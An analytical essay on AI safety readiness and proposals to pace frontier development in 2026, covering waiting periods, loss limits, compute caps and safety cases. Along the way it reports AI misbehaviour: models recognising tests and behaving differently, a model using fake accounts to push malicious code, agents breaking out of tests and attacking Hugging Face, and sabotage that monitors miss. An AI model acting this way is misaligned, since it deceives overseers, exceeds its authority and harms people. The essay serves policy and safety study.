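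OpenAI has set itself a standard for responding to alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. An outside auditor could check from the records whether staff followed this rule, but the rule applies only when the monitor has raised an alert.

### Models that suspect a test

Many indicators of alignment depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

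Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in one in every hundred situations where it doesn't suspect a test, but always behaves well when it does. If it suspected none of 1,000 tests, evaluators would expect about ten cases of misbehaviour and would almost certainly see at least one. If it suspected 95% of them, only 50 tests would be informative, and the chance of seeing even one case would fall to about 40%. The company might then report an almost perfect score for a model that misbehaves far more often in use than in testing.

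This assumption is pessimistic, since a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. But the tests alone can't establish that, and discarding the cases where a model mentions a possible test wouldn't be enough, because a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

The problem makes real improvements hard to interpret. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Both the institute and Anthropic found it the most aggressive model in their tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. If awareness was the reason, the test had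 become less informative, and the better behavior would not show that safety had improved.

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how oversight may change as AI advances. The paper treats oversight as a combination of audits before a model's release, monitoring during its use and investigations after incidents, which can partly compensate for one another. If a model can tell when it is being audited, monitoring becomes more important, because the audits were supposed to predict how the model behaves in real use. But monitoring gives less warning, since the model is already in use.

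### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

A failed test is in one respect more informative than a pass, because a model that misbehaves even though it may suspect it is being tested gives its developer a clear reason for concern.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected to use it in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had performed worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

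This readiness test stopped a release, and it did not depend on how fast OpenAI's research was moving. The comparison with a predecessor also resembles a rate test. If a new model is more capable but less likely to stay within its instructions, the safety margin has probably shrunk, and people can recognize this without quantifying the margin.

However, a rule that each model must only match the last one would be too weak. If two successive models each exceed their authority in 1% of tasks, but the first works on its own for an hour at a time and the second for a day, the second can do much more damage. The standard has to rise with capabilities, which brings back the question of how much.

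The decision also shows that a company can rule against its own product even when doing so hurts the company. Outsiders still don't know exactly what the threshold was or how far short of it the model fell. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, so the test delayed a product without stopping the research. The test was also for deciding whether to release a model, and OpenAI had never intended to release the model that caused most of the trouble at Hugging Face.

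### Why the indicators don't add up to a score

AI capability is measured in benchmark scores, task lengths or effective compute, while safety readiness is measured in completed goals, types of attacker, percentages and days. Nobody knows how many percentage points of monitoring compensate for a doubling of effective compute, so we can't subtract one measure from the other to get a margin. A company could score each readiness indicator and compare the total with a capability index, but the result would depend mainly on the weights it chose.

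An average would be misleading even if the units matched, since the weakest protection may decide the outcome.

Several protections against the same danger can work together, though. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one task in 1,000 and monitors miss a tenth of the attempts. If the two are independent, only one task in 10,000 contains unnoticed sabotage. But a model that recognises when nobody is monitoring it might attempt sabotage only then. The monitors could then miss nearly every attempt, raising the rate of unnoticed sabotage to almost one task in 1,000. To combine the indicators, an evaluator therefore has to know which protections cover the same danger and whether they would fail together. In OpenAI's July tests, several protections were missing at once.

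The company usually makes these judgements itself. It also decides which evidence outsiders see, as METR found when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it considered most informative about the pace of research. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. But he also expects developers to act on obvious dangers that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far.

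### Deciding without a common unit

A defender of relative thresholds can answer that a company doesn't need a single score. A pilot going through a checklist before take-off checks the brakes and the fuel separately, without weighing one against the other. An AI developer could similarly be required to show, before training or using its next model, that monitoring covers all high-risk work, that named attackers have failed to steal a test file, and that outside reviewers accept its argument about misalignment. The company would have to wait if it failed to meet any of these conditions. This also avoids the problem of averages, because a good result on one condition can't make up for a bad result on another.

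I think of calendar dates as the nearest thing to a shared unit for such a list.

Anthropic's roadmap already allows the comparison because it gives both a forecast for automated research and target dates for safeguards. The forecast may be wrong, but a company can revise it and see at once which safeguards would then be late.

The checklist works well in aviation because engineers have learned from many accidents what belongs on it. AI developers have much less experience to draw on. Before July, few lists would have included a condition about agents leaving messages for one another across separate tests.

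A reviewed argument can cover dangers that a list leaves out, but reviewers need specific claims to assess. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them safer. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too.

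This is a strong objection to treating a reviewer's approval as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using reviews to stop a company, because a reviewer can judge the evidence inadequate without knowing how to measure the risk. If development must wait until the argument is convincing, vague claims count against the company.

A yes-or-no review still gives no warning that the margin is shrinking. Reviewers could give one by stating what would end their approval. For Anthropic's July models, approval that rested mainly on limited capabilities could have lapsed once a model showed that it could plan sabotage without revealing it in its written reasoning. With that condition stated in advance, the company would have known which ability to watch for and which safeguards to finish before a model acquired it.

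## Proposals to pace development, September to December 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, interpreted this as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified capability level. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described pacing as choosing to go faster when security and resilience are good and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. Pacing in this sense is a relative-speed policy. Leicht complained that nobody knew what it would mean in practice, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed version if nobody worked out a better one.

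By early December, people at Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project had proposed rules specific enough to compare. Most wanted safety work to keep up with capabilities, but several of their rules would apply whether or not it did.

### Amodei's plan of September

Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". That goal is about speed relative to safety readiness. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take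 over the entire internet.

The second reason doesn't depend on acceleration. If alignment stays as poor as it was in July and capabilities keep rising, slower progress only delays the danger he described.

Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considered the models of 2026 well worth studying. He believed even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment.

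His plan had three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees;
- companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

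The first step makes the others checkable but does not slow development. Anthropic committed to it alone. It is modeled on banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The second step calls for both an absolute limit on the rate of progress and a relative limit in the form of safety standards. At this stage it was a plan for agreeing on rules, so it did not require a company to slow down if its safety work stalled.

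### A wait before each model can improve the next

Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined possible legislation. It included the outside testing and the power to block releases that he had proposed in June, and would also require companies to assess the risks of new frontier models and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training or its use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. That power is a relative rule because it depends on a judgement about safety rather than the pace of development.

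The most specific proposal was a speed limit. Amodei described AI's role in building AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding what was happening. He called this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thought no company should do it.

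He suggested separating the two with a waiting period, and Lifland quotes the proposal in full. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

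A waiting period limits speed without anyone having to measure it. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes a year, and developers need each generation to build the next. However fast the building becomes, a 90-day wait would limit progress to about four times the normal pace, a 60-day wait to about six times, and a 14-day wait to about 26 times. The wait would have to be six months to limit progress to twice the normal pace, which is Anthropic's research threshold. These ceilings are too low in one respect, because a company can keep using its previous model during the wait.

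The wait also has more effect as research speeds up. If no work happened during it, 75 days would add about 40% to a six-month development cycle and about 250% to a one-month cycle. The wait can be applied without a baseline or an estimate of how much of the acceleration AI has caused. Needing both has made Anthropic's own threshold hard to apply.

Auditors would need to know when the company finished training a model and which model did each piece of research. Deciding what starts the rule's time period is harder. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could make many small improvements, none large enough to count.

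Amodei's waiting period combines an absolute limit with a relative one. Its initial length doesn't depend on a company's safeguards, but the agency could extend it if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's 14-day version has no such agency, so on its own it is a purely absolute limit and ends after two weeks even if the safety team has learned nothing.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". The objection affects how long any wait would need to be. A few extra months per model could be enough if alignment is mainly a matter of careful work with known methods, but if it needs discoveries that nobody has made, there is no reason to expect them within 90 days.

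Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, such as how carefully a company trains a model and whether it holds the model back when something looks wrong. This is a good reason to think care reduces risk, but it does not support his further claim that care can make the risk "very small".

### Pachocki's limit on pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting what models have learned rather than how quickly they learn it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, and that the industry should track how good the predictors are.

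The measure is pretraining loss. A model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over the text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other. A loss of 0.90 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

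OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

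Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of being tested. He wants developers to agree, before first using such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack one another's safety cases. At the new rate of improvement, OpenAI's models would pass through that loss range in about seven weeks, and a single large training run could skip it.

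He then proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage.

This is an if-then commitment for a whole industry. The limit is a fixed level of capability, measured by loss, and companies may pass it only when safety is ready. The condition for continuing is therefore relative to safety readiness, and the rule does not depend on the pace of progress. Companies have to stay below the limit until someone invents the new monitor, however long that takes, whereas none of the waiting periods is open-ended in this way.

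Choosing where to set the limit would be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at a loss of 0.75 might come well before any new danger or just after it. Pachocki's promise also needs a standard for how well the new monitor must work, and a company that wanted to resume training would prefer a weak test.

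### Whether anyone can compare or enforce it

Davidmanheim, a forum writer, pointed out that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's average loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 125, its model's average is 0.72, so that model seems much closer to the limit. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would stop Anthropic first. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this isn't hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

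Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, thought a company could easily make its loss worse while hardly harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim answered that most other measures are easier to manipulate, though he agreed that deliberately sabotaging a particular test would be easy. An auditor would need access to the training process, not just the final figure, to have a chance of catching such sabotage.

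A more serious problem is that pretraining is only the first stage of training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observed that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Most of the progress came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

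Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying predictors were equally good, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same applied to closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's worth of progress would take about 23 months. If AI has already doubled the pace of research, halving it would only restore the earlier pace.

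Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over, especially if a limit pushed companies to put all their effort into the later stages. Even so, the estimate is a problem for Pachocki's rule. If safety work stalls, the rule stops pretraining, but capabilities keep rising, perhaps at half speed, so the gap between capability and safety keeps growing.

Even people who doubted the limit welcomed OpenAI's publication of the data. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on in many possible pacing schemes. A METR employee, speaking personally, preferred a limit on perplexity to one on training computation, because much of the recent acceleration seemed to come from using chips more efficiently.

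### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought that using it as the basis for a limit had three drawbacks that a complete pacing scheme would have to mitigate.

His clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. Faisal gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
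|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point difference in their scores. A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores range from 130 to 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

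A limit on pretraining would also give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. OpenAI's agents broke out of their tests partly to get better scores, and reinforcement learning rewards models for scores. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Once the limit was lifted, they could apply all they had learned at the same time. The average pace might fall while the next step became much larger, which would be worse for safeguards that have to be ready when it happens.

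As Faisal describes it, Kaplan's counter-proposal has three measures:

- a score for capability after all training is complete;
- direct tests of whether models can evade safety monitors;
- an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research.

Auditors working inside the companies would verify the figures for models that outsiders can't use. The first measure covers capability level, the second covers one part of safety readiness, and the third is close to Anthropic's existing speed threshold. Together they address Pachocki's blind spot and add a readiness test that is more concrete than a promise to develop a better monitor.

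A set of measurements becomes a limit only when someone specifies which combination of results would require a company to stop. Suppose a model's capability score rises by 10 points, it evades monitors no more often than before, and AI research is 30% faster. These three measures alone don't determine whether development should continue. The evasion rate would matter most if safety work stalled, since a stronger model would probably evade the same monitor more often, unless it recognised the test and avoided evasion while being tested.

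### Caps on research computing power

The AI Futures Project wanted to limit the inputs to research rather than its outputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposed that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the share of chips used for capability research be capped.

A company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the total for each category. In an example disclosure, 64% of computing power goes to capability research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to research without significant capability benefits. Under pacing, capability research falls to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51% and the other research to 11%.

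Larsen and Dean count any experiment that serves both safety and capability as capability research. This closes the easiest loophole, since a company gains nothing by labelling an experiment as safety work if it makes models more capable. But some valuable safety research, perhaps including work on how weak models can supervise strong ones, would then compete for the capped share.

They acknowledge that basic logging isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown when companies have a strong incentive to cheat. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), the fuller version of the proposal, argues that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the cap but not defeat it.

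A cap on research computing power would slow automated research more than research by people, because AI researchers also run on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. In this model, cutting research computing power from 64% to 15% of the total would reduce the pace of software progress to about 52% of its previous level if labour stayed the same. If AI did all the research and its labour shrank in proportion to computing power, the pace would fall to 23%.

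Tadepalli also disputes METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more chips for experiments, and AI's own share falls below half after allowing for those chips. If AI caused half of a doubling, progress would be only a third faster than it would have been without AI (2 ÷ 1.5). Anthropic would then be far from its threshold, even though the pace had doubled. A cap avoids this dispute because it applies to the chips regardless of what caused the acceleration.

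A cap set as a share of total computing power, unlike one set as a fixed amount, loosens as companies buy more chips. If computing power triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of a baseline year, 15% of the total after about 16 months equals 64% of the original total. Research would then have as much computing power as it had just before the cap began, though it would still be slower than without a cap.

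Caps are an absolute rule, so a company's allowance doesn't depend on how good its safeguards are. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, the runaway stage of AI-driven research, by about a year. They say the delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

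Where the chips go instead also matters. In their example, customers gain more than four times as much computing power as safety research does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of this choice. In the model, taking chips from customers speeds up safety work without changing when new capabilities arrive, while taking them from capability research also gives safety researchers more time. If full-speed development had a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on would cut the risk to 51%. If the chance were 25%, it would fall to 14%. In both cases, the best tested rule that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point.

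This is the best quantitative argument for speeding up safety work without limiting capabilities. But it assumes that more computing power reliably produces more safety knowledge, and some safety work depends on judgement or calendar time. A 51% chance of catastrophe is also too high to accept.

### The dispute over safety cases

Amodei's November essay favoured blocking the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", but the AI Futures Project disagreed. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a common form of this relative rule. To deploy a model, a company has to argue convincingly that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, development halts until the company answers their concerns.

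Westover first objects that the rule examines the wrong thing. A company can be dangerous without deploying a dangerous model, for example if thieves steal its algorithms and use them elsewhere. The rule may also take effect too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, although the brakes may work less well than expected. Rivals and foreign governments also find it harder to believe a company that promises to stop later than one that slows down now.

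These points are stronger objections to a narrow safety case than to relative rules in general. A safety case could cover stolen algorithms, and reviewers could require a margin that allows for delays in slowing development. Anthropic's recommended standard already requires an argument about theft.

The other complaint is harder to answer. Westover thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to make judgements without a principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies would carry on as before with the reviewers' approval.

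In its October review, METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models probably low but the company's argument inadequate. A strict rule requiring an adequate argument would have halted development, while a lenient one accepting the reviewers' best guess would have let it continue. Westover expects pressure to produce the lenient version, but also lists the risk that safety cases could stop development for too long and let an adversary get ahead.

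As a temporary measure, Westover would accept a six-month lag before companies could use new models for AI research, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for that purpose, or a limit on research computing power at zero or 10% of spending at the end of 2026. Ideally, Westover thinks, a competent organisation would decide at every moment how much AI research was good to do, which would be a relative rule with a wider view of safety. Westover prefers fixed limits for now because nobody can assess readiness well enough, and because evidence such as the attack on Hugging Face already shows that full speed isn't safe.

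That argument is persuasive for a temporary limit, but it doesn't show when to lift one. A government that capped research in January 2027 would have to decide a year later whether safety work had progressed enough, and would need the science of risk assessment that Westover says is missing. Stein-Perlman made this objection to Pachocki's limits, but it applies to any temporary limit.

There is also a dispute about which fixed limit is best. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger would rather block the internal use of models than reallocate computing power. In reply, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps about as good as deployment lags or slightly better in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has longer-term benefits. They also distinguish lags that cover only the developer's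 own use of a model from lags that cover customers too. If only the developer's use is delayed, a rival could pay to use a new model for AI research before its developer was allowed to.

| Rule | Kind | Who decides | What auditors could check | If safety work stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Mixed | The law, then an agency | Training dates and logs of which model did the research | The wait ends unless the agency extends it |
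| Anthropic's 14 days | Absolute | Anthropic | The same, with inside access | The wait ends |
| Pachocki's loss limits | Mixed | Developers together | Loss on a shared text, and whether the milestone is met | Pretraining stops, later training may not |
| Research computing cap | Absolute | Whoever sets the share | Logs of chip use | Slower progress continues |
| Safety-case pacing | Relative | Outside reviewers | The argument and its evidence | Development halts, if the reviewers hold firm |

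The rules that are easiest to verify do the least when safety work stalls, while the rule that responds best to a stall relies on reviewers' judgement. Amodei's wait could avoid part of this trade-off by setting a minimum for companies that auditors can check and adding a judgement of readiness. Its success would then depend on whether the agency was willing to use its power to extend the wait.

### How much time the rules would buy

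Lifland reports estimates for two milestones from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The first is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
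| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. The estimate for 14 days assumes the wait continues throughout the takeoff, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. All the figures are medians of wide distributions, so the true delay could be much shorter or longer.

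The first milestone moves back by roughly the length of one wait, and the second by up to about two. Presumably the first moves less because people still do much of the research before it, so keeping the newest model out of that research slows it relatively little.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining has a much smaller effect. In the model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company continued its other research during the six weeks, so it could keep improving its methods and start pretraining from a better position.

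In September, Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By Lifland's estimates, the proposed legal wait would add only about two months before AI research is fully automated, and Anthropic's trial about two weeks. An agency could lengthen the legal wait, and the other principles might add some delay. Still, either Amodei thinks less time is necessary than he suggested in September, or the November rule is only a first step.

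Lifland calls the proposals a step in the right direction. He welcomes the 14-day trial partly as practice, since a company that has never kept its best model out of its own research will struggle to organise a longer wait in an emergency. But he and his colleagues think it will take many years to make the risk very small, and they would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an international agreement. Davidmanheim also wants all training to stop until there are agreed rules.

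The modellers favour a longer slowdown than Amodei does, which might give them a reason to make short delays look useless. But they called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and rated it well above the pretraining delay, which suggests they weren't dismissing everything Anthropic did.

### Opponents of slowing down

Other critics think slowing down is the greater danger. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid AI progress depends on investment that would be hard to restart. Investors are easily frightened, in wolajacy's view, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", in which only gradual improvements in chips moved the field forward. In the same essay, wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

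*Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) had taken the opposite view earlier that month. It argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. Grace compares refusing to stop for fear of losing AI forever to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again. Grace also thinks the harm from regulating too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating too little.

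The investment argument is plausible against a long halt but weak against most rules proposed that autumn. A 14-day wait would hardly deter investors. In Larsen and Dean's example, a cap would nearly triple the computing power available to paying customers, which could raise revenue in the short run. Investors might still leave if they expected the next generation of models to arrive years late.

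Competition with China is a more common objection. Amodei shares this concern enough to reject a pause, because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. This effect would help preserve the American lead, but it would weaken if Chinese companies came to rely on their own research.

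Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not a research lead of a few months. As AI does more of the research, extra computing power increasingly speeds up research and does the work of additional researchers. This might leave the United States room to limit capability research. In a rough calculation, if China has 100 units of computing power and uses 64% for capability research, it devotes 64 units to that work. If the United States has 900 units and caps capability research at 15%, it can still devote 135, about twice as many.

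But American companies don't pool their chips, and one objection Parrack considers is that China might. If four companies shared those 135 units equally, each would have about 34, roughly half of China's total. A 15% cap would then leave the United States ahead of China overall but each American company behind it, unless the government let the companies work together or set the cap higher. The nine-to-one advantage also depends on export controls. If those controls failed, the United States couldn't slow down as much without losing its lead.
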